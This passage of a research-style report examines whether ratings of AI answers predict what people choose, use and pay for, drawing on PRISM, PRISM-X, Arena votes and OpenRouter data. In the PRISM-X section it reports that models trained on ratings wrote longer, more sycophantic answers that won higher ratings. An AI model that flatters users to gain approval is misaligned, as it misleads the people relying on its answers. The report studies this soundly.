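In the second row, both weights are twice as large in behaviour as in the ratings. A unit of length is still worth 1.6 units of accuracy, so A still wins, by a wider margin. In the third row, a unit of length is worth only 0.2 units of accuracy, and B wins. A developer who trained on the ratings would get the right winner in the second row but the wrong one in the third.

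Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, set out the test:

1. Fit a logit to each source separately and add up the two log-likelihoods, which measure how well each model fits its data.
2. Fit both sources together, requiring the second set of weights to be a multiple of the first.
3. Double the loss of fit and compare it with a chi-square distribution. The degrees of freedom are the number of shared attributes minus one.

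A large result means the two sources differ in more than scale. The comparison leaves out constants such as c, the general appeal of having any paper towel, because those can differ between a survey and a shop even when tastes are the same.

The test needs data on other pairs besides answers A and B, because a share of 65% shows only that the weight on length exceeds the weight on accuracy by 0.6. Weights of 1.6 and 1.0 fit that share, but so do weights of 0.7 and 0.1. Suppose the analyst has 100 ratings and 100 behavioural choices for pairs that differ by one unit of length, and as many for pairs that differ by one unit of accuracy. If the shares match the weights in the table exactly, the test result is 0 when behaviour doubles the weights and about 6.8 when tastes differ. A result above 3.84 rules out a difference in scale alone at the 5% level. With only 50 ratings and 50 choices for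 each kind of pair, the result when tastes differ would be 3.4, and the test would miss a difference that reverses the winner.

If answer A is reliably rated higher but people reliably choose or rely on answer B, and the two differ only in length and accuracy, then ratings and behaviour must weight those qualities differently. A difference in scale can't explain the reversal, because multiplying a lead by a positive number never turns it into a deficit. Agreement on the winner is much weaker evidence that the weights are the same.

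### How ordinary goods have done on the test

Hensher and colleagues counted more than a dozen applications by 1999, with few serious rejections. They concluded that many reported differences in preferences were really differences in noise.

One of their examples comes close to the rating of AI answers. Morikawa compared actual choices between rail and car in the Netherlands with a survey in which people said how strongly they preferred one of two options. The weights were proportional, and the scale of the survey answers was 0.27 times that of the real choices. At that ratio, an option that wins 57% of ratings would win 75% of real choices. The ratings were thus much noisier than behaviour, the reverse of the usual pattern for survey choices. (Hensher and colleagues describe the error variance as about four times larger. In their model that is the ratio of standard deviations, so the variance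 was about 14 times larger.)

Other data are less reassuring. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, studied travellers who could go by train, bus or car. Actual trips implied that business travellers would pay about 1,500 yen to save an hour on the main part of the journey, while survey answers implied about 400 yen. A model fitted to both sources, using the same weights for time and money in each, gave 560 yen. The estimates were imprecise, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

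The paper does not report the scale-or-taste test, but its published log-likelihoods are enough to run it: −149.25 for the trips, −271.18 for the survey and −427.59 for the combined model. The combined model's log-likelihood is 7.16 lower than the sum of the other two, and doubling that gives a test statistic of 14.3. With four shared attributes, the test has three degrees of freedom and a 5% significance threshold of 7.8, so scale alone does not explain the difference. The result probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats each person's answers to several survey scenarios as independent. The survey model also left out rail passengers, whom the trip model included, so the two sources may describe people with different tastes.

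Carson and Groves add that the test is poor at detecting strategic answers. When a respondent names her second choice for tactical reasons, the model tends to treat the answer as noise. The result can then look like a difference in scale when people were misrepresenting their preferences.

### What the test would need for AI answers

No published study seems to have used this test to compare ratings of AI answers with behaviour. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied it to hypothetical choices about ethical principles in AI systems, made by 829 people in four countries. It found that the countries differed in more than scale, but like the work of Chen and colleagues, it compared only stated preferences. *MixDPO* (2026) describes a training method that borrows from the same branch of economics and lets the strength of preference vary within the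 rating data. That variation is close to scale, but the paper doesn't compare the ratings with behaviour.

A proper test would need ratings and behaviour for the same kinds of prompts, with the same attributes measured in both. Someone other than the raters would have to check accuracy, since the raters' impression of it is part of what the test examines. Length and accuracy would also have to vary independently. If longer answers in a usage log also tend to be more accurate, researchers cannot tell from the log whether users wanted length or accuracy.

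Behaviour is also difficult to study because users mostly see one answer at a time. Researchers could show each user one of several answers at random and record whether they used it, rewrote it or gave up. A logit model can handle the choice between using an answer and not using it, just as it handles the choice between buying a towel and buying nothing.

Asking the same people to rate and use the answers would rule out differences between groups, but using an answer may change how people rate it. Haghani and colleagues describe experiments in which people rated goods, chose between them and rated them again. After a hard choice, people rated the chosen item higher and the rejected item lower than before. People who rate answers after using them may therefore be partly justifying their choice, so ratings should be collected before use or from a comparable group.

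Chen and colleagues found that estimates of a person's weights were poorly reproducible when that person had rated only a few answers. A first test would therefore do better to estimate a group's average weights than to compare each person's ratings with their own behaviour.

### Does the survey evidence carry over?

There is reason to expect a similar gap in ratings of AI answers, because many raters have no use for the answer, lose nothing if it is wrong and are not spending their own time on it. Some of these problems are worse than in a survey about steak, where the respondents are people who eat it. They could also distort the taste weights, and therefore how answers are ranked, whereas the best-documented error in price surveys is in the overall level of what people say they would pay.

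The counterargument is that surveys have measured weights fairly well. Most early applications of the scale-or-taste test found no serious difference in tastes, the Swiss survey's results were close to real votes, and the answers from Morikawa's Dutch respondents were noisy but had the right relative weights. Raters of AI answers also see the actual product, and picking the better of two answers is easier than naming a price.

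That record is reassuring about ratings of qualities readers can see for themselves, such as clarity, tone and humour, but much less so about ratings of accuracy. The Swiss respondents read each applicant's origin and education, and people in a travel survey read the fare and the journey time, but neither group had to work out whether that information was true.

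## Do people give high ratings to what they say they want?

Some AI assistants have a settings page where users can describe the answers they like, such as accurate or concise ones. These descriptions are stated priorities. If they predicted ratings, a developer could adapt an assistant to each user by asking a few questions. Comparing stated priorities with ratings doesn't measure hypothetical bias, because ratings are stated preferences too.

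*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison possible for individual people. The researchers recruited English speakers born in 75 countries and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Participants filled in the survey of priorities before they saw any answers. The researchers then asked them to have two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Participants rated answers from 21 models, and the researchers recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 that participants never saw. The researchers also told the models to write no more than 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings.

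After each conversation, participants rated how well the top-rated answer had done on the attributes from the survey and how much each attribute had influenced their choice. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between these reasons and the priorities participants had given in the survey, and suggested that the topics, the models or the task design might be responsible.

### Length raised ratings, though nobody asked about it

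Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of the PRISM ratings, from 1,396 participants. They compared only answers to the same prompt, because some people rate everything generously and some prompts are easy to answer, either of which would distort a simple comparison of high and low ratings. If a participant rates four answers 80, 60, 50 and 30, the average is 55, so the analysis uses the differences from that average, +25, +5, −5 and −25. Someone who rated every answer 15 points higher would produce the same differences.

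The researchers then measured twelve features of each answer's text and fitted this regression:

rating = a + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂ + m + p + error

Here a is a constant for the conversation, each x is a feature and each w is that feature's weight. The terms m and p adjust for which model wrote the answer and where the answer appeared on the screen. Each weight is therefore the difference in rating associated with its feature when the prompt, model, position and other eleven features are the same.

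Length had the largest weight, although the survey had no question about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.56 more points. Relevance to the prompt, measured by how similar the two texts were, added 3.69 points, and lists and headings added 1.93. Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" lowered ratings by 2.14 points. Praise for the participant, such as "great question", made almost no difference, although experiments on sycophancy test its effect more directly.

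Longer answers may also have contained more information, so the 5.56 points don't show that padding raises a rating. Length was also capped, and the median answer had 57 words, so "longer" often meant a few more sentences. In their comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% for shorter ones. Those proportions and the weight on length could easily be different with today's much longer answers.

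### Did priorities predict the weights?

Participants said that nearly every attribute was important. On the 100-point scale, helpfulness averaged 90, factual and informative answers 89, and good writing 87. Only answers that reflect the participant's own values averaged much lower, at 54. Chen and colleagues therefore used relative priorities, which show how far each attribute was above or below the participant's own average.

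They matched each of the seven attributes with a text measure and let its weight depend on the participant's priority:

weight = β + γ × priority

If people reward what they say they want, γ should be positive. Someone who puts safety well above her other priorities should give more points to cautious answers than other people do. On average across the seven attributes, γ was 0.09 with a standard error of 0.08, so it could easily be zero. Even the top of the 95% confidence interval, 0.25, is much smaller than the weight of 5.56 on length. Helpfulness was the clearest exception, since people who rated it as more important gave somewhat more weight to relevance.

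The text measures may be inaccurate, so Chen and colleagues don't conclude that people don't know what they want. The last column below shows how closely each measure matched participants' own view of the answer, where 0 means no link.

| Attribute in the survey | Text measure | Link with participants' view |
|---|---|---|
| Well written and coherent | Few defects, such as breaking off mid-sentence | 0.09 |
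| Several viewpoints | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | 0.08 |
| Reflects my values | Similarity to the participant's description of herself | 0.02 |
| Factual and informative | Numbers and capitalized words | 0.01 |
| Helpful and relevant | Similarity to the prompt | 0.01 |
| Creative | Variety of vocabulary | 0.01 |
| Safe | Phrases such as "be careful" | −0.01 |

Five of the seven measures were almost unrelated to what participants perceived. People who care about facts have no reason to rate an answer higher for its capital letters. Length was more closely related to whether participants saw an answer as factual and informative (0.09) than the measure designed for that purpose was.

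### Cues and perceptions

The lens model is a standard way for psychologists to describe this problem. In it, a judge uses visible cues to estimate the truth, which is called the criterion. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013) gives the example of physicians who looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and estimated how long each patient would live. The slides supplied the cues, and the criterion was the number of months the patient survived.

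*Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (2026) sets out the usual version, in which the analyst fits two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the judgement and one to predict the criterion. If a cue has a large weight in the first and none in the second, the judge is relying on an uninformative cue.

People who rate AI answers can't see directly whether an answer is informative, so they infer it from cues such as length, numbers and layout. When they say they value informativeness, they mean the quality they infer, but a text measure captures only one possible cue for it. They can therefore know what they value even if their stated priorities are only weakly linked to that measure.

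Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing the text measures with other people's perceptions. They split the participants in half and used one half to work out how factual, creative or safe each of the 21 models seemed. They then checked whether people in the other half who prioritized an attribute gave higher ratings to the models that seemed strong on it. Those people did, and the average γ rose to 0.93 (standard error 0.23).

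Models that seemed strong on one attribute mostly seemed strong on all of them, but two checks suggest that general quality doesn't fully explain this result. When the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute, the average fell to −0.06. When they removed the models' general quality and kept only their particular strengths, the average was 0.29, still clearly above zero.

The comparison with the text measures is not entirely fair, however, because a model's reputation averages many people's opinions, which removes noise, while a text measure describes a single answer. The researchers also tried combining all twelve features into a better measure of each attribute. That gave an average γ of 0.42, but the combined measures still predicted participants' perceptions poorly. PRISM therefore shows that the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure, but not how small the gap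 would be with a good one.

People's comments were more informative about length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This was also true when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities for the seven attributes did not detectably help predict how much weight they gave length.

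The evidence from comments has two weaknesses. Comments about a conversation showed no detectable link with the weight on length in that same conversation, where one might expect the closest match. The automatic rules used to find requests also missed about four in five of them. In a check on 7,518 fresh conversations, the rules marked only 22 as asking for shorter answers. Since 7% of participants is nearly 100 people, most of the marked requests must come from the comments used to develop the rules, where nobody has reported how accurate the rules are.

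### How well do people know their own weights?

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little access to the causes of their judgements, and that when people explain a choice, they mostly offer a plausible theory of what should have mattered. More recent experiments suggest that people can understand their own choices much better than that, at least when the attributes of the options are easy to see.

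In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films scored on nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights inferred from their choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Many people had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly.

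Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a conjoint survey about high schools. Participants chose between hypothetical schools that differed in graduation rate, test results and similar attributes, then stated how much each attribute had influenced their choices. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights inferred from their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across four studies. Because 14 choices give only a rough estimate of anyone's weights, the correlation was 0.79 even in a simulation of people who knew their weights exactly.

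These results conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues compared attributes within each person, so a participant did well if she knew that size had mattered more to her than traffic. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one attribute, so participants did well only if those who reported giving graduation rates a high weight gave them more weight than others did. That is harder, because nobody sees how other people choose. The test of priorities in PRISM also uses this harder comparison.

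Still, in both sets of experiments people knew a good deal about their own weights. Self-knowledge was harder to show in PRISM because participants stated their priorities before the task and nobody labelled the answers as factual or creative. So an average γ near zero is weak evidence that people lack insight. A proper test of insight would need many more ratings from each participant, and independent judges to score each answer on the attributes.

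The reasons PRISM participants gave afterwards fit this account. People who said they chose an answer because it was factual had usually rated it as factual, but their reasons had little relation to the measured features of the text. A participant may correctly report that an answer seemed factual without knowing that its length made it seem so. However, participants gave their ratings and reasons on the same form after choosing, so they may have made the two agree.

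### One priority for every kind of prompt

People's general priorities may also fail to predict their ratings because people want different things from different answers. In PRISM, length had more weight when the topic was controversial or the prompt was long, while relevance had less weight on controversial topics. The weight on length varied about as much between conversations as between people.

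Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, found a similar pattern in 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Accuracy and clarity explained many choices in votes about computer science and humour explained almost none, while humour and originality mattered more in votes about arts and humanities. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, inferred these reasons from the answers; the voters didn't give them. When 50 people checked a sample, they found its reason convincing in over 70% of cases. The study shows which differences between answers were associated with winning, but it has no stated priorities to compare them with.

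A person's stated priority can be true and still predict her ratings poorly, because it may apply only in some contexts. For example, someone who says that creativity matters to her may mean that it matters in stories.

### Does knowing a person's priorities help to predict her ratings?

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher in a conversation the analysis had not yet used. A model that treated everyone alike was right for 65.8% of pairs. They then added personal information, including priorities, demographics, comments and earlier ratings, but the largest gain was 0.13 percentage points. A more flexible model that still treated everyone alike gained 1.11 points. Even combining priorities with the models' reputations, where the average γ was 0.93, added only 0.02 points. Priorities were linked to ratings, but too weakly to be useful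 for prediction.

People differed in how much they favored longer answers. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven gave longer answers lower ratings. But most participants had only six conversations, too few to identify those people. PRISM-X later found that training a model on a person's own ratings was only slightly better than training it on everyone's.

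A second dataset, *LiteraryTaste*, has fewer people but more choices from each. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) paid 60 readers $100 each to answer 34 survey questions, mostly about their reading habits and tastes, and then choose between 100 pairs of literary extracts. The extracts were about 150 words long and included poems, novels and AI-written passages. The researchers trained a model on 90 of a reader's choices and tested it on the other ten. It predicted 75.8% of them correctly, while most models that used the survey answers predicted between 50% and 62%. The researchers concluded that stated preferences were of limited use.

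The 75.8% is probably too high. The researchers tested the model on the same ten pairs after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. A program that guessed at random in ten independent attempts and kept its best score would get about 74%. Successive rounds of training are not independent, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it could still be large. A simpler method that didn't select its best round predicted about 62% of choices from the reader's earlier ones. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 61% with only the reader's survey answers and demographic details.

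That near tie doesn't prove that the survey answers were useful either. With no information about the readers, o4-mini predicted which extract most of them would prefer about as well as the best trained model. It may have used the same general knowledge to predict individual readers' choices. Chung and colleagues did not check this, because for those predictions they always gave it survey answers, examples of the reader's choices or a profile based on those choices. Adding the survey answers to a few examples raised its accuracy by about three points, but adding them to a profile made no difference. Their other models had to learn from 60 readers how 93 numbers describing each reader relate to taste. PRISM, with over 1,300 usable profiles of seven priorities, is much better suited to that question.

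Literary taste may also be hard to put into a questionnaire. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* estimates that written criteria can capture at least 85% of people's shared preferences in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but as little as 61% in fields such as creative writing and peer review. Algorithms searched thousands of texts for those criteria, so a reader filling in a form would probably do worse. The estimates cover only shared tastes, so they are weak evidence of how well one reader can describe what sets her apart.

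### Wanting facts and rewarding facts

PRISM tests factuality least well, though it is the priority that matters most for advice. Participants put factual and informative answers near the top of their priorities, but nobody checked whether the answers they rated highly were correct, so the lens model's criterion is missing. The text measure counts numbers and capitalized words, and the reputation measure depends on how factual a model's answers seemed to other participants. Someone who says that facts matter most but gives high ratings to answers that only look factual would appear consistent on either measure. She would discover the mistake by acting on the answer, which no one in PRISM had to do.

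## Do ratings predict which assistant people choose?

A subscriber to an assistant pays for weeks of use, on questions she hasn't thought of yet, and gives up whatever a rival would have done better. The best test of whether ratings predict which assistant people choose would follow people from their ratings to their subscriptions. PRISM-X, the follow-up to PRISM, took participants only 52 minutes on average, but it collected ratings, bids and behaviour from the same people about the same models.

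### Ratings, bids and attention in one session

Kirk and colleagues gave each of their 530 returning participants four models to talk to, without telling them which was which. One was an unmodified Llama model from Meta. They had trained a second version on everyone's PRISM ratings, and a third that also adapted to the participant's own ratings. The fourth received a description of the participant with each prompt.

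The participants went through four rounds: one on any topic, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they did three things:

1. They typed a prompt, read all four answers and picked a favourite.
2. They continued all four conversations side by side for at least two minutes.
3. They ranked the models, rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each model.

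On average, the first picks, ratings and bids ranked the models in the same order. The ratings and bids below are differences from the unmodified model.

| Model | Picked after one answer | Rating | Weekly bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the participant | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Given a description | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

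Individual participants were less consistent. The model that a participant rated highest also got her highest bid in 72.3% of rounds. But the model she favoured in her ratings, rankings or bids was also the one she favoured in her behaviour in only about 30 to 39% of rounds. Two random picks among four models would agree 25% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the agreement between ratings and bids is 0.63, while the agreement between behaviour and ratings, rankings or bids is between 0.07 and 0.19.

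The 72.3% is weaker evidence about purchases than it seems. Participants bid soon after rating the same conversations, so many may have just converted their ratings into dollar amounts, and nobody paid anything. But unlike people answering a hypothetical survey, participants had reason to think their bids were real. The instructions promised a subscription, at cost price, to anyone whose bid for a randomly drawn model covered that cost, and participants learned only in the debriefing that they could not have one. Carson and Groves would call the question consequential for anyone who believed the instructions.

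The low agreement with behaviour is also hard to interpret. Kirk and colleagues measured which model each participant wrote to first after reading the opening answers, how many messages they sent to each model and how much they typed. But the researchers had told participants to talk to every model enough to form an opinion, and participants sent each one about three messages. The best-liked model received only 0.1 more messages than the unmodified one. Such a small difference is weak evidence of anyone's favourite, and with so few messages, ties for first place are probably common.

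People also write more when something goes wrong. When a model failed to produce a reply partway through a conversation, its rating fell by about 8.5 points, yet participants sent it 1.85 more messages. Longer conversations have more chances to fail, which explains some of the extra messages, but some participants probably also repeated their question.

A better benchmark for behaviour would be which assistant a person opens the next day, when no researcher has told her to try them all. Ratings are unlikely to match even that choice perfectly, because two direct reports from the same person often differ. In 68.8% of rounds, the participant gave her highest rating to the model she had just ranked first.

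A measure can rank models correctly for a whole population even when it is wrong about many individuals. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the part of each participant, read that person's conversations and rank the models. It agreed with the participant's first choice in only 40.1% of rounds. But when the researchers estimated each model's overall strength from GPT-4o's rankings and from the participants' own, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99. Only the top two models, which were nearly tied, swapped places. Leaderboards attempt the easier task of ranking models for everyone, so weak predictions about individuals are not much evidence against them.

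Each extra 100 characters in an opening answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being picked. At equal length, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale, as graded by another AI model, was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. Both models trained on ratings wrote longer answers and were more sycophantic than the others. The session was too short to test whether these qualities would also keep users subscribed. A user may enjoy agreement for ten minutes and tire of it after a month, or may come to depend on it.

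### Rating the AI higher and choosing the human

People may also choose an answer based on who or what produced it, which a rating of the answer alone can miss. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) tested this with expressions of sympathy in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Participants imagined a distressing event, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They then chose between two decks of cards, labelled "HUMAN" and "AI", and received a reply that really came from the source they picked, with ChatGPT writing the AI replies. They rated the reply on statements such as "Reading this response makes me feel comforted", using a seven-point scale.

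| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 to 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 students | Crisis responders and selected online writers | 62.1% | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 online | Other online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

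In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and said for each whether they wanted a reply from a human or an AI. They knew that the researchers would obtain replies to two of the six from the source they had chosen, so their choices had a small consequence.

In all four studies, people chose humans more often than AI but rated the AI replies higher. The preference for humans was moderate compared with the 50% expected if people were indifferent. About a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose the AI in most cases.

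The choices and ratings also concerned different things, because participants chose a source before reading anything and then rated the words they received. Someone can reasonably prefer a clumsy note from a person to a graceful one from a machine if she cares that somebody took the trouble to write it. In the Social Science Research Institute's October 2026 *Q&A*, Cameron suggested that he might accept less skilful empathy from a close friend for the sake of the relationship. But the human writers in these studies were strangers, and Wenger and colleagues accept that a general dislike of AI advice could explain the result equally well.

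Inexperience is a less likely explanation. In the first three studies, participants made 16 or 20 choices and saw the quality of a reply after each one. Cameron also said in the interview that frequent AI users were no more willing to choose AI empathy.

The ratings are limited because participants rated only replies from the source they had picked. In the fourth study, the comparison covers the 119 people who received one human reply and one AI reply. It leaves out people who always chose humans and might have rated an AI reply lower.

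From ratings alone, a developer might have concluded the opposite, that people in distress would turn to an AI first. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared AI and human replies to other people's experiences. They preferred the AI replies, even to those of crisis responders and even when they knew which replies the AI had written. Two chatbots differ much less than a chatbot and a person do, but users choosing between chatbots may still care which company runs each one or what it does with their data.

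### What an Arena vote records

The Chatbot Arena leaderboard, launched in 2023, has visitors compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two models that the site has picked. She can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, it is a tie or both are bad. The site then shows the models' names. It uses the votes to calculate one Bradley-Terry score per model. On the logit scale, a lead of 0.41 means winning 60% of the votes that pick a winner.

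Arena visitors vote for the answer they like better after a few minutes, without knowing who made either model or what it costs. Their votes are therefore a fairly clean test of how good the answers seem, but they leave out much of what affects whether someone subscribes.

Developers have a strong reason to raise their scores, and some have had more opportunity than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about two million votes and found that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

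Publishing the best of many results inflates a score even when every version is equally good. If chance shifts each version's score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. In practice, versions also differ in quality, so part of the gain from picking the highest scorer may reflect a real advantage in winning Arena votes. But the company may have passed over a version that works better elsewhere.

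The companies with the most votes also had the most data to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received a combined 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

This shows that a developer can gain a great deal on Arena by preparing for its particular mix of prompts. High scores may still reflect usefulness, since training on real people's questions could also make a model more useful. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. They disclose this in the paper.

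### An unchanged model can start to disappoint

A leaderboard ranks models against each other, but someone deciding whether to pay for an assistant at all compares it with having none. Arena's "both are bad" button gives some information about that decision. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), by the team that had compared priorities with ratings in PRISM, uses the button to study whether people's standards change.

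The analysis covered 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

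Chen and colleagues explain this with a threshold. A voter picks the better answer if it meets her standard and otherwise rejects both. If better models elsewhere raise her standard, she will reject more pairs without changing her mind about which answer in each pair is better.

The rise was about as large when the researchers compared votes from the same voter over time, so it does not come only from fussier people joining the site. However, they identified voters by network address, which several people in an office or household can share. Harder questions could also explain part of the rise. The rise remained after the researchers adjusted for each prompt's language, content and difficulty, but they had to rely on labels for these because the public log contains no text.

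Across the whole site, models improved and users' standards rose by roughly the same amount. An average model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average model from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. A model could therefore keep its lead over an old rival while more of its users decided that neither was worth paying for, and the ranking would not show this.

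### Why similar models need more than one score

Arena's single score also assumes that votes are equally consistent for every pair of models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on the public log of 1.8 million votes. They let a multiplier k stretch or shrink the gap between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(r_A − r_B)))

The factor k, which multiplies the log-odds of a win predicted from two models' scores, was set to 1 for unrelated models. The estimates were 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. In one pair of Llama 3 models, the scores implied that the larger would win 60.3% of decisive votes against the smaller, but it won 64.7%.

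One explanation from choice theory is that two versions of a model share most of their quirks, so a voter who likes those quirks likes them in both answers. In the random utility model, the errors for the two options then rise and fall together and partly cancel when the voter compares them, leaving a less noisy comparison of the details that differ. If the errors for unrelated models are independent, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between the errors for two versions.

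The size of the effect is uncertain. It falls to 1.19 for two versions of a model if ties count as half a win for each, as they do on Arena, and newer data from 2025 give 1.24 with a wide margin of error. Correcting for the effect barely changes the order of the leaderboard. But without the correction, a company comparing a new version with the old one would underestimate how clearly voters prefer the new one.

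The same similarity causes a larger problem for anyone who turns scores into market shares. Suppose two companies each have one assistant, with equal scores and half the market each. One company then releases a near-copy of its own assistant. The logit model predicts a third of the market for each of the three products, so that company's total share rises to 67%. If the copy takes users only from the original, those two products have 25% each and the other company keeps its 50%.

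Bakshi and colleagues had AI models, instead of people, choose among three answers. Across many prompts, an answer that nearly copied another took its votes mostly from the one it copied, although the effect was weaker within a single prompt.

### What usage data add

Usage records reflect price, habit and experience with the product, which blind votes leave out. Much of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. They pay by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Switching models there takes little work, so usage should respond quickly when a better model appears.

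In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that new models on OpenRouter gained users rapidly and settled at a stable level within weeks. Some releases mainly took usage from competing models, while others mainly brought in new users. A single score for each model cannot distinguish these outcomes because it contains no information about which models people were already using.

As prices fell, firms also bought better models instead of just paying less for the same quality. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. In a later journal version, Demirer and colleagues report that the intelligence score of the typical model in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year. But the score measures what a model can do, and people don't always rate capable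 models highest.

Price and measured intelligence leave much of the demand unexplained. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models' share of tokens stayed below 30%, although these models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence. This may be partly because buyers want the most capable models, which are mostly closed. Buyers may also care about reliability, legal terms, a familiar supplier, or qualities of the answers that the intelligence score doesn't measure.

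The preliminary estimates suggest that short-run demand is only moderately sensitive to price. The estimated elasticity is just above one, so a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% and total spending hardly changes. None of these studies isolates the effect of speed, although a developer could leave a slow model despite preferring its answers.

OpenRouter's users also want different things than Arena's visitors do. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that creative roleplay and programming help were especially popular. A model that suits roleplay could win many users despite a middling overall score. The researchers work for OpenRouter and an investment firm. Their data cover only people who use a marketplace, so they may leave out companies that have settled on one supplier and buy from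 it directly.

### Habit and the first assistant

Developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, but most mainly use one. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in April 2026, the latest month in its data. The median application sent all its tokens to a single model. Demirer and colleagues found that more firms had begun to use several models, but most still relied mainly on one. They take this as a sign that firms were trying out alternatives.

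Buyers seem to switch models more readily than they switch suppliers. On OpenRouter, an average of 70% of the ten models with the highest spending stayed in the top ten over four weeks, compared with 92% of the top ten developers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that 11% of teams at large companies changed their supplier within a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a supplier they already had.

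Market shares can still move quickly when few customers leave. According to the same paper, Anthropic's share of large companies' spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Total spending was growing fast, so a supplier could gain share by winning new projects without taking over old ones.

Habit can hide which assistant's answers people prefer. In an invented example, assistant B wins 60% of blind votes against assistant A, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds. But A came out first, so 80% of people already use it, and avoiding a switch is worth 1.5 to them on the same scale. B's lead among those people becomes 0.41 − 1.5 = −1.09, so only 25% of them choose it. Of the 20% who have no assistant yet, 60% choose B. B's total share is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 60% = 32%. Someone who saw only the market shares would wrongly conclude that most people prefer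 A's answers.

| Influence on the decision | Blind vote | OpenRouter usage | Paying for a chat app |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good an answer seems at first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it works when used | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Price | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who makes the assistant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effort of switching | No | A little | Often more |

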